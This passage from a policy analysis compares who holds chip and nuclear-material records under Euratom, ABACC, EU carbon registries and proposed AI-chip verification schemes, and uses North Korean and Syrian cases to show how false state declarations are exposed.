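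The Commission also recruits the inspectors, who obtain and verify the operators' records under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). They have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. The host state may send its own officials with them, provided that this does not delay the inspection. If anyone blocks an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice to order it. The Commission may also penalise a company directly. The penalties, in order of severity, are: a warning, the loss of special benefits, placement under outside management, and the withdrawal of nuclear material.

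The IAEA works alongside this system. The Community, its members without nuclear weapons and the IAEA have had a joint safeguards agreement in force since February 1977 and an Additional Protocol since April 2004. France, which has nuclear weapons, has a separate agreement. The Commission does for the whole group what a national accounting system does elsewhere. It collects the operators' reports, may pass the data to the IAEA, and sends its own inspectors to sites that IAEA inspectors also visit.

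National governments have therefore largely lost all four powers over the civil accounts. Operators enter the data, while the Commission stores it, checks it and decides on most requests to end safeguards on waste. A ministry cannot change a figure on its way to the central record, because the data does not pass through the ministry. To falsify the accounts, a government would have to get the operator to lie every month to the Commission, which can inspect and penalise it.

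The government can still put pressure on an operator, which works under its laws and may belong to it. Direct reporting also doesn't reveal a secret plant, because no operator there files reports. The regulation exempts French sites and materials assigned to defence. A government can also take back all four powers by leaving, as Britain did when it withdrew from Euratom in 2020 and set up a national system. As far as is known, no member without nuclear weapons has tested Euratom's safeguards with a secret bomb programme, so Euratom has built its good record under fairly easy conditions.

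### ABACC: two neighbours inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil chose a mutual arrangement. Both had developed uranium enrichment under military governments in the 1970s and 1980s, outside full international safeguards, and each had reason to wonder about the other's intentions. They created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) on 18 July 1991, according to the agency. Its founding agreement took effect that December and covers all nuclear material in all nuclear activities in both countries (*ABACC's Records Auditing Procedures*, 1997).

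Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine sites, and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones. According to ABACC, inspectors first go to the agency for a briefing and to collect their instruments and metal seals, then carry out the inspection with the site operator present. Afterwards they write a report, return any unused or removed seals, and enter the results in a common database. Argentina has two enrichment plants and Brazil has three, so each country can send inspectors who know the technology.

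ABACC checks accounts that the governments of Argentina and Brazil help to produce. National authorities prepare the accounting reports, according to ABACC (2023), which describes a training course where inspectors practised joint audits with the IAEA on shared software. The IAEA takes part under an agreement with both countries and ABACC.

Checking is the power that national governments have most clearly given up. Experts from the neighbouring country now do it, working for a joint agency. The agency also keeps its own set of accounts, so neither government can quietly rewrite an old report. To hide a loss at a declared plant, a government has to deceive people from the country with the strongest interest in finding it. National authorities still largely handle data entry and control everything outside the declared sites.

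Mutual checking is more vulnerable to collusion than checking by Euratom or the IAEA, because two governments that both wanted some freedom from the rules could overlook each other's violations. The IAEA's presence guards against this, since the agency owes neither country anything. ABACC also followed several years of reconciliation, in which the two presidents visited each other's once-secret plants. Its example therefore shows that mutual inspection can convince outsiders that two countries have already decided to stop competing, but not that it can catch a partner determined to cheat.

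### Carbon registries: a central check on national ledgers

In the EU's carbon market, governments first kept their own ledgers and then moved them to a central body. Under the EU emissions trading system (ETS), which began in 2005, power stations and factories must surrender one *allowance* for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can buy and sell allowances, which exist only as electronic entries. At first each member state kept these entries in its own registry, and the European Commission ran a central log that automatically checked the transactions.

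The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, used a similar design worldwide. It gave industrial countries emission budgets, divided into units with serial numbers, and each country kept its units in a national registry. The UN climate secretariat ran an *international transaction log*, which began operating in late 2007 and connected to the EU registries in October 2008.

When a country wanted to transfer units abroad, its registry sent the proposed transfer, with the serial numbers, to the log. The log's software checked whether the units were in that registry, whether anyone had already cancelled or used them, and whether the sale would take the country below a required reserve. If a check failed, the registry had to stop the transfer. The secretariat regularly compared its own record of holdings with the national registries' records. Governments still entered the data and kept the day-to-day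 ledger, but they could not create extra units or sell the same one twice without producing a mismatch.

A government could still exploit a gap in the rules. In March 2010 Hungary sold about two million carbon credits that companies had already handed in to meet their EU obligations. The log checked for breaches of Kyoto's rules, which allowed the sale because Hungary had not yet used the credits towards its national target. Some of the credits reappeared on a European exchange, where buyers could have used them a second time.

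Early in 2010, criminals used emails to lure account holders to fake registry websites that captured their passwords. In November they stole allowances worth about €24 million from the Romanian account of the cement company Holcim, according to The Wall Street Journal (2011). In January 2011 they attacked several registries in quick succession, beginning with Austria's.

The best-documented theft was in the Czech Republic. After a bomb scare emptied the registry's offices, hackers changed the recorded ownership of accounts and transferred allowances out. The registry's staff missed the theft, and a trading company, Blackstone Global Ventures, discovered it when it logged in on 19 January and found its allowances gone. The company had lost 475,000, according to Climate Action's *Cyber hackers expose cracks in EU emissions trading scheme* (2011). Forest Trends' *European Commission Halts Emissions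 Trading After Registry Breach* (2011) put their value at €7 million.

Press estimates of the total stolen, listed in European Sources Online's *Cyber-theft halts EU emissions trading* (2011), ran to about €28 million. At the Czech price of nearly €15 each, that is a little under two million allowances. Accounts differ on which registries the thieves hit. Agence Europe's *CO2 market suspended following online attacks* (2011) lists Austria, the Czech Republic, Greece, Poland and Estonia, while I4CE's *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS* (2011) lists Romania and Italy instead of Poland and Estonia.

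The central logs did not stop these transfers. The serial numbers were genuine and the allowances were where the registry recorded them, so transfers ordered with stolen credentials met the formal rules.

At 7 p.m. on 19 January 2011, the European Commission suspended nearly all transactions in every national emissions trading registry, including those that nobody had attacked. Its *Announcement of transitional measure* (2011) cited "recurring security breaches in national registries over the last two months". Companies could still receive and surrender allowances. Before a registry could reopen, its government had to supply an independent report confirming that the registry met minimum security standards (European Commission, *Statement on the suspension of the EU ETS national registries*, 2011). Germany's registry, which had escaped the attacks, was among the first to resume, on 4 February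 (Umweltbundesamt, *The German Emissions Trading Registry*, 2011). Spain's was the seventh, on 16 February (European Commission, 2011).

The EU had already decided to abolish national registries when some observers, among them JD Supra (2011), expected the thefts to build support for doing so. A directive of April 2009 provided for a single registry to hold allowances issued from 2012 onwards. In June 2012 the Commission moved more than 30,000 accounts from the national systems into this Union registry. The new registry also had stronger security, including a delay before many transfers took effect.

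The move took storage out of national control and put transactions under one set of security rules. A thief could no longer look for the least protected of some thirty ledgers, although one successful attack on the central system could now do more damage. National administrators still open accounts and check applicants' identities. Companies still report their own emissions and private verifiers check the figures, so a false figure would enter the central registry as easily as it had entered the national ones.

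Criminals stole the allowances, not host governments, and the national registries were among the victims. The thefts are evidence that scattered ledgers can be insecure, but they provide little evidence about host-state capture. Blackstone complained because it had lost allowances. If a government and a data centre operator agreed to report falsely that chips had been scrapped, neither would have a reason to raise the alarm.

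Central custody also gives more control over allowances than it could over chips. An allowance exists only in the registry, so whoever controls the entry controls the asset, whereas changing a chip's entry does not move the chip. The closest equivalent to the chip in the carbon market is a factory's emissions, which the Union registry has never measured.

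## Who would hold the records in proposals for AI chips

Most proposals for AI chips follow the nuclear pattern, in which companies report to their government and the government reports to an international body. They differ in how much they rely on national governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would have each state compile its own register and send it to a treaty body. Baker sketched a similar system in 2023, with inspectors who sample chips. In the same year, Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a directory of chips and their owners. The OHGOOD proposal gives the register to a non-profit organisation. Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), would have national regulators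 oversee companies and an international body certify the regulators. The United States is moving towards tracking exported chips without a treaty.

The table compares who would hold each of the four powers of custody. Where a proposal does not specify who would hold a power, the entry gives the arrangement that the proposal's other rules imply.

| Proposal | Enters data | Stores the authoritative copy | Checks against real chips | Corrects and closes entries |
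|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Host state | Treaty's technical body, from registers that states compile | Inspectors from member states, coordinated by the technical body | Host state updates its register; technical body approves transfers and certifies destruction |
| Baker | Host state | International organisation | International inspectors, by sampling | Host state, subject to inspection |
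| Shavit | Chip makers and owners | The checking party, which could be a government or an international body | The checking party's inspectors, by sampling | The checking party, from owners' reports |
| OHGOOD | Manufacturers, sellers, buyers and operators | Non-profit organisation | Nobody, unless governments lend it inspectors or legal powers | Non-profit organisation, from company reports |
| Trager and colleagues | Companies | National regulator | National regulator, whose work an international body reviews | National regulator |
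| US export tracking | Chips, exporters and foreign customers | Manufacturer or US government | Location signals or site audits | Manufacturer or US government |

### A national register with a copy abroad

Article V of the draft treaty gives each state 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters may have to move them into a larger building and use them remotely. By the same deadline, the state must send a register of these clusters to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's specialist staff, and then update it at least every 90 days. The register must include serial numbers only "where available", which could leave gaps for older or unusual hardware.

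The state writes this register itself, but it cannot take back versions it has already sent. If its January register lists 20,000 chips and its April register lists 19,400, the technical body can look for the destruction certificates and transfer notices that would account for the missing 600. Article V does not specify which version counts if a government disowns an earlier register, so a real treaty would have to settle that.

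A state must announce each planned transfer at least 14 days ahead, even one within the same city. Inspectors may watch the move, and the technical body can demand chain-of-custody records. The body must also approve the transfer first, although Article VI presumes approval when chips move within or between member states. In most cases, then, the rule would mainly create a dated record abroad before the chips leave the building. This would help with resales inside one country, which otherwise leave no matching record abroad. It would not help if the government moved the chips secretly, because the technical body would learn of the move only when someone looked for the chips and failed to find them.

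Article VI covers new chips. Monitoring begins in the factories that make the processors and high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data) and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. If monitors cannot track a factory's output, the factory must stop making AI chips. This monitoring is probably the draft's best protection against host-state capture, because someone other than the host state would write the first record of each chip, even for chips made on its own territory. The draft notes that China has an emerging domestic supply chain. Foreign monitors in Chinese factories would see chips that never appear in any exporter's records, but they would need to know about every factory.

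Inspectors would come from the member states, and the technical body would coordinate them. An Executive Council would oversee that body, initially with the United States and China as its only members, each able to veto the body's decisions. The draft centralises only the functions it describes as impossible to leave with governments, and it assumes that Washington and Beijing will run their own verification in parallel. It explains that each power needs to be satisfied by its own evidence and wants to give up as little autonomy as possible. An international body would therefore keep the registers, while the two rivals would do much of the checking on each other.

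Military data centres stay in the system, unlike nuclear material that a state withdraws from safeguards under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153. Article VII lets the technical body use more automated equipment and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. That compromise may be necessary to get either power to sign, but it reduces physical checks at the sites where a government could most easily hide something.

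### How much a state could leave out

The draft treaty proposal concedes that bringing chips into declared facilities may not give enough assurance if a country could "purposefully undermine its own domestic centralization efforts". Outsiders would find larger hidden clusters more easily than smaller ones. The proposal considers a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, because of its footprint and power use, and says intelligence services could probably locate one with around 10,000. It treats detection at 1,000 as uncertain and expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

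A fairly small hidden cluster could break the treaty's limit on training. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which it calculates would take 16 H100s about two years, on optimistic assumptions about how efficiently they run. That is roughly 11,700 chip-days of work:

16 chips × 730 days ≈ 11,700 chip-days

About 130 hidden H100s could therefore reach the limit in 90 days, the time between two updates of the register, and 1,000 could do it in 12 days. A state that wanted a much more capable model would be easier to catch, because a run 100 times larger would need about 13,000 chips for 90 days, and intelligence services could probably locate a cluster of that size.

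The first 120 days are a particular weakness because the technical body would have no earlier register to compare with the first one. A government could use that time to split up clusters or move chips to sites it did not intend to declare, although the draft forbids both. The authors consider a staged alternative in which states would declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 within the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would match the order in which intelligence services could check the declarations, but the authors acknowledge that it would also give states more opportunities to hide their smaller clusters.

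### Sampling chips from a list

Baker set out an early design for chip accounts in an annex to a study of nuclear verification, and labelled it hypothetical rather than a policy suggestion. States would report their chips to an international organisation, whose inspectors would then check a sample of chip identifiers. The annex deals separately with sending chips to undeclared sites, running them there, and tampering with chips at known sites. Tampering matters because Baker expects built-in mechanisms to monitor what the chips compute. Inspectors would use the accounts to decide which sites to visit, partly to confirm that nobody had removed or altered those mechanisms.

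The custody arrangement resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency's and shares its main weakness, which is that the host state still supplies the list. For political reasons, Baker recommends setting up an incomplete system early, with legal powers that governments can extend quickly if they become more worried about AI. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones. Reporting locations to an outside body also has a precedent. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the two superpowers told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases.

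Shavit's proposal starts with what the chips compute rather than with national accounts. Software on each chip would occasionally save a record of the model the chip was training, which inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about the training run to explain that record. Inspectors would check a sample of chips, so they would need a reliable list of all chips and their owners. Shavit proposes a chip-owner directory to provide this list, and supply-chain monitoring to stop anyone from building up a large stock of unlisted chips.

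Sampling works only if the directory is complete. If a developer used 2,000 chips for a banned training run and all of them were missing from the directory, no sample drawn from it, however large, would include any of them.

Under Shavit's design, either a national regulator supervising companies or a foreign body supervising a state could do the checking. This choice matters for an international agreement because if the national regulator kept the directory, the host state would control the list from which inspectors draw their sample.

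### Rivals, intermediaries and a non-profit register

Governments can check each other's chips and records directly or through an intermediary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, discusses this choice, the use of neutral sites, and whether an international institution is desirable.

If two powerful rivals check each other directly, neither has to trust a third party whose staff the other might influence. But each has to admit the other's experts to some of its most valuable data centres. Other countries would have to take the results on trust, since few could afford their own inspectorate. An intermediary would serve more governments and could receive details that a host state would refuse to give a rival. For example, a state might let a treaty body hold the full list of serial numbers at a military site on condition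 that the body told the other side only whether the numbers matched a sample. Holding such lists would make the body an attractive target for spies.

A neutral site is a place that neither side controls, where experts from both could examine records or chips taken from a data centre. The host state would find it harder to tamper with testing equipment that it never possessed, but it would still control the data centre. If its officials picked the chips to send, they would send ones that matched the register, so inspectors would need to choose the serial numbers themselves and watch the chips leave.

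OHGOOD takes the idea of an intermediary further by giving the register to a non-profit organisation that deals directly with companies, as the European Commission does under Euratom, rather than through a ministry. But a non-profit lacks the Commission's powers to inspect sites and punish operators unless governments grant them. It could compare a foreign manufacturer's report with a local buyer's, and if they differed, it could publish the discrepancy or ask the manufacturer to stop supplying that buyer. It could do very little if a government ordered its own companies to report a domestic sale that never happened.

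A non-profit's advantage is that it would not have to wait for a treaty. A handful of manufacturers could start reporting their sales voluntarily, and the register would already cover several years of production by the time negotiators needed it. That would reduce the number of chips known only from a state's first declaration.

### Certifying the regulator instead of the company

Trager and colleagues would give an international body an even smaller role. Their proposed International AI Organization would set standards and certify whether a state's system for regulating AI met them, but it would not license or inspect individual companies. Similarly, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines but does not oversee the airlines itself.

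States in the scheme would back certification with trade rules. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to that country. These penalties would give a government a reason to build a competent regulator even if it cared little about the standards.

If chip registration were among the standards, the national regulator would have all four powers of custody, and the international body would judge how well the regulator used them. Auditors could ask whether the regulator had enough staff, whether the law required companies to report sales, and whether the regulator had ever fined anyone for failing to report. These questions help identify a weak regulator but are poorly suited to detecting a dishonest government. Such a government could supervise private companies strictly while running an undeclared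 cluster of its own, and a good audit result might make its false records more convincing.

The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it would not on its own verify a limit on military development. The strongest argument for it is that governments might accept it soon, because companies would not have to give an international body their customer lists and no foreign inspector would need to enter a data centre.

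### Tracking by the supplier state

A *supplier state*, whose companies design, make or export the chips, can keep records of chips abroad without the host state's help. The United States is close to requiring this by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters protect advanced AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them.

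The bill does not specify that mechanism. According to Newsroom America, the options are inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department would choose among them under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". A company that knew when the auditors were coming could move incriminating hardware before they arrived.

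Who writes the record would also depend on the mechanism. If the Commerce Department accepted statements from foreign buyers, people living under the host state's laws would write it, as they do in a national accounting system. Signals from the chips would bypass both the buyer's staff and the local ministry, if nobody could forge them.

The committee's text applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Covering transfers within a country goes further than ordinary export paperwork, which stops at the border. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

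The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but it had cleared its main political obstacles. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that Scott's was the last approval the plan needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

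Chip companies have disagreed about whether tracking would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements.

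Nvidia has since announced its own tracking requirement. On 30 November it said that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software is meant to let these companies prove where their chips are, and a new compliance chief will report to Nvidia's chief executive and board, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Faisal adds that the software can track chips for US government audits. Nvidia gave no starting date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the tool's coverage at 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million counted worldwide in the figure Koopmanschap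 and Barten cite.

### What a location signal can show

The usual method of checking a chip's location relies on the time that a message takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a question and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance ≈ 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

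A reply after two milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 km away. Someone can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so the calculated maximum is usually greater than the actual distance.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is now in Beijing, but it may not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait.

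An international agreement would need more precise location data than export control does. A US official looking for smuggled chips mainly wants to know which country they are in. Under a treaty, inspectors may need to detect whether a government has moved 1,000 chips from a declared commercial data centre to a secret laboratory ten miles away. A signal accurate to 20 miles would not show the move, so the register would still appear correct.

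### Why host states might distrust the supplier

Supplier tracking takes data entry and storage away from the host state, which makes a false declaration harder to sustain. It also gives a foreign company or government ongoing information about the country's computing industry. The supplier could use the records to justify cutting off future deliveries, yet the host state may have no copy of them and no way to correct a mistake. A government might also reasonably worry that software able to report a chip's location could collect other information or stop the chip from working.

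China has already raised such concerns. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A year later Beijing condemned the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That objection is weaker evidence that China distrusts tracking, because the package also restricts sales of chips and chipmaking equipment.

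Nvidia would be an awkward custodian for the United States as well. It earns money from the customers whose chips it would track, and it still made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in its most recent quarter, according to Faisal. Tracking customers closely could reduce its sales, and a government that relied on its records would need some way to check them.

The Chip Security Act also covers only chips abroad. Under an AI treaty, the United States would be a host state too, with a very large domestic stock of chips. China would have no reason to accept American records as proof of where those chips were. Chinese companies that make their own AI chips could set up a matching system for their exports. If both countries then sent copies of their export records to a treaty body, that body would have independent evidence about chips that crossed a border. It would still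 need monitors in the factories and inspectors in the data centres for American chips in America and Chinese chips in China.

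## False domestic records and what contradicts them

A government that has secretly taken chips from a registered data centre must still account for them in its records. It can claim that the chips never arrived, that their owner sent them abroad, that they broke and were scrapped, or that they are still in their racks. As in uranium accounting, whoever writes every figure can make the account balance, so a checker needs at least one figure that the government did not write, and where to find it depends on the claim.

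### Four false claims

If the host state orders an importer to under-report a delivery, the exporter's sales record, its customs filing and the carrier's waybill will all contradict the importer's report, and the host state controls none of these documents. The importer may reply that the seller kept the missing chips or that thieves took them on the way, so inspectors also want proof of delivery, such as a payment or a signed receipt. Baker proposes filming shipments in transit and checking the receiving data centre soon afterwards. Smuggled chips are harder to attribute to a government because their paperwork names a buyer in another country.

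When a host state records chips as sent abroad, the checker has to ask the receiving state for its import record. A genuine re-export produces an entry there with the same serial numbers and a slightly later date. The host state's own customs stamp is weak evidence because its officials issued it.

The most convenient false claim for a cheater is that chips were scrapped, because destroyed chips leave very little behind. Baker suggests stationing inspectors and cameras where owners destroy chips, or making owners store dead chips until they are obsolete. Storage should be cheap, since chips are small. Business records may help too. At the draft treaty's figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents, 4,000 chips cost roughly $125 million when new. A private company that lost them early would probably claim on its insurance or return them to the manufacturer under warranty, though a military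 laboratory might do neither.

A physical count tests the claim that chips are still in place, provided that inspectors check the chips' identities as well as their number. Otherwise an operator could borrow chips from another site for the day. Baker points out that an operator could also claim to have just shipped out the chips the inspectors ask to see. A minimum holding period between receiving a chip and shipping it would close that loophole.

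### A register that balances

Suppose a state has imported 100,000 chips. Its register lists 3,000 as re-exported and 5,000 as scrapped, which leaves a book inventory of 92,000. Inspectors visit the data centres, check the serial numbers and find all 92,000, so the records show no chips missing.

An analyst then looks for outside evidence. The country that supposedly bought the re-exported chips confirms that 500 arrived. Inspectors watched 1,000 of the scrapped chips being destroyed, but they have only the host state's certificates for the rest.

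| | State's figure | Confirmed from outside | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-exported | 3,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Scrapped | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Still in place | 92,000 | 92,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 93,500 | 6,500 |

The inspectors counted correctly, but the state has not shown what happened to 6,500 chips. If they were H100s, they could reach the draft treaty's training limit, which takes about 11,700 chip-days, in less than two days.

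There may be an innocent explanation. The receiving country's customs service may have recorded the chips under the wrong code, and recyclers may have shredded 4,000 chips before anyone thought to invite an inspector. But at the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, breakdowns alone would take 11 years to reach 5,000. The serial numbers also help to judge the state's account, which would be plausible if the 4,000 chips were all an old model from a data centre that closed, but not if they were nearly new and came from a dozen sites.

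### Requiring a second signature

Now suppose that an entry closes only when an outside party countersigns it. The receiving state signs for an export and an inspector signs for a destruction. The register can then close 1,500 entries instead of 8,000, so the state's book inventory is 98,500:

100,000 − 500 − 1,000 = 98,500

98,500 − 92,000 = 6,500

The gap is the same size, but no one has to suspect the state to find it. Under the earlier rule, an analyst had to doubt 8,000 closed entries, request foreign records and compare them. That might take a small inspectorate years, and the recycler could have gone out of business by then. With countersignature, the chips stay on the state's account, and at the next count the state must produce the chips, their remains or a signature.

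Nuclear safeguards already contain both halves of this rule. INFCIRC/153 sets a condition for closing entries on used-up material, and it ends safeguards on exported material once the receiving state has assumed responsibility for it.

Such a rule could hurt honest states. A slow customs office abroad could leave them with thousands of chips apparently missing, and an unfriendly buyer could withhold its signature to embarrass them. The treaty body would therefore need the power to sign in the buyer's place after examining the evidence. It would also need its own copy of the register, or at least a continuous view of it, because a government that could close entries without a signature might do so. Moving the database abroad without the signature rule would achieve much less, because the foreign keeper would still close entries on the host state's word.

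Neither method would reveal chips that the state made at home and never recorded, because there would be no entry to match or countersign. If its factories had made another 10,000 unrecorded chips, the government would be hiding up to 16,500, but both calculations would still give 6,500. The government could also put 6,500 of these chips in the empty racks. A simple count would then come to 98,500, and the gap would disappear. Inspectors would have to check the chips' identities to notice the substitution.

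### North Korea's plutonium declaration, 1992–1993

In real cases, outsiders have often had to work with less direct evidence than a missing import record. North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it sent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an initial report on its nuclear material. The IAEA told the UN Security Council the following year that the report listed a nearly completed plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel and a small quantity of plutonium separated there in 1990. North Korea maintained that it had carried out only one extraction campaign there.

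The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how inspections contradicted that account. Inspectors arrived in May and sampled the plutonium and liquid waste that North Korea presented as the products of the campaign. Inconsistencies began to emerge in July. The plutonium did not match the history North Korea had given for the fuel, nor did it match the waste.

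Analysts can compare plutonium with waste because the mixture of isotopes in used fuel depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Some of those isotopes also decay at known rates, which helps date the plutonium's extraction. Plutonium and waste from the same extraction campaign should show the same history. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the mismatch suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. The samples could not show how much. In January 1993 the agency's officials told North Korea that the undeclared amount might be grams or kilograms.

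More waste samples might have narrowed the range. In September 1992 agency officials briefly visited a building under military control at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre that appeared to have one storey. Later information indicated that it had another level below ground. American satellite images showed two structures that the initial report had left out, both of a type that normally stores nuclear waste, according to an account on a United Nations website. North Korea had planted trees to disguise them.

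North Korea refused access, saying the sites were military and the agency was using information from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the initial report, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. On 9 February 1993 it requested a special inspection, which its agreement with North Korea allowed when the state's information and explanations were inadequate. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March. On 1 April the agency's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and decided to report the case to the Security Council.

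North Korea's false declaration helped the inspectors because it made specific claims about one campaign, one set of fuel and one body of waste, which they could test within about two months. When the claims failed the test, the agency had grounds for demanding access that did not rest on American intelligence alone. The inspectors still didn't get into the buildings, and the amount of missing plutonium remained unknown.

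Chips offer no equivalent of those samples, so inspectors would have to rely on records held by suppliers, buyers and carriers. Unlike isotopes, these records can show how many items are missing and, if they include serial numbers, identify each one.

### Syria's barite

In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Western intelligence agencies later told the IAEA that the building had housed an undeclared reactor, and the IAEA eventually concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build one.

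Part of the evidence concerned barite, a dense mineral that builders can add to concrete to block radiation. According to IAEA findings quoted by Baker, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of it between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for shielded radiation therapy rooms in hospitals but supplied nothing to support this, and the purpose stated in the shipping documents was acid filtration. After the attack, the Syrian agency asked for deliveries to stop, and the rest of the order never arrived.

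The shipping papers did not mention a reactor either. The buyer often supplies the end use stated on such papers, so Syria may well have given its supplier one explanation and the inspectors another. The discrepancy made the hospital explanation hard to believe but did not prove what the barite was for. The cancelled delivery is more suggestive, because hospitals would presumably still have needed their treatment rooms.

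The same kind of evidence could expose an undeclared data centre. Baker includes purchases of data centre equipment among the things verifiers could monitor. Suppose a company reports no new sites but imports enough network switches and cooling units for another 5,000 chips. It would have to invent a use for them that matched what it had told the suppliers, perhaps years earlier.

In Syria, however, the papers became useful only after intelligence agencies had identified the site. Contradictory paperwork has mostly confirmed suspicions that began with a tip. Baker finds that tips from intelligence agencies were the main prompt in three of the four countries where the agency investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities (Syria, North Korea and Iran). In the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the war.

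### Syria's chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty banning them, has spent 12 years trying to verify a different Syrian declaration. Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a chemical attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government declared a stockpile and 27 production facilities. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 facilities, and other countries helped destroy the declared chemicals shipped out of Syria in 2014.

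The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) states that inspectors still could not consider Syria's chemical weapons declaration accurate and complete in May 2026. They had reported 26 outstanding issues since 2014 and resolved only seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had been unable to verify.

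The OPCW (2024) distinguished these problems in a statement just after Assad's fall that December. Syria might never have declared some weapons, and it had declared others but inspectors could not verify what had become of them. The second group resembles the 4,000 scrapped chips in the example, which the state listed and then removed from its stock without an outside witness. Once the objects are gone, a later inspection may be unable to show whether the state destroyed or hid them.

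The change of government gave inspectors far better access. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. By May 2026 it had visited over 20 and judged that at least four might be sites Syria should have declared. That month its inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several sites. The rockets were the same type as those used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* quotes Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, as saying the find confirmed that the old government had "withheld information".

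Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that others should examine its findings carefully. The new government has an interest in exposing the old one, so the documents it hands over warrant some caution. But that interest is a poor explanation for the munitions, which turned up at sites the OPCW visited after saying for years that the declaration was incomplete.

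Syria then added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August. This was the OPCW's first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. On 26 November the agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, also under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). Because outsiders witnessed the destruction, there should be no doubt in ten years about what happened to those weapons.

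The old government's internal papers may resolve some of the remaining issues. Syria had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents by mid-October, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). A state needs reasonably accurate records to run a secret programme. Inspectors can compare these records with what the state declared, but they rarely see them while the same government is in power.

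Evidence can also disappear under a cooperative government. In early 2026 the Syrian army began investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a location near Aleppo that the OPCW already knew about.

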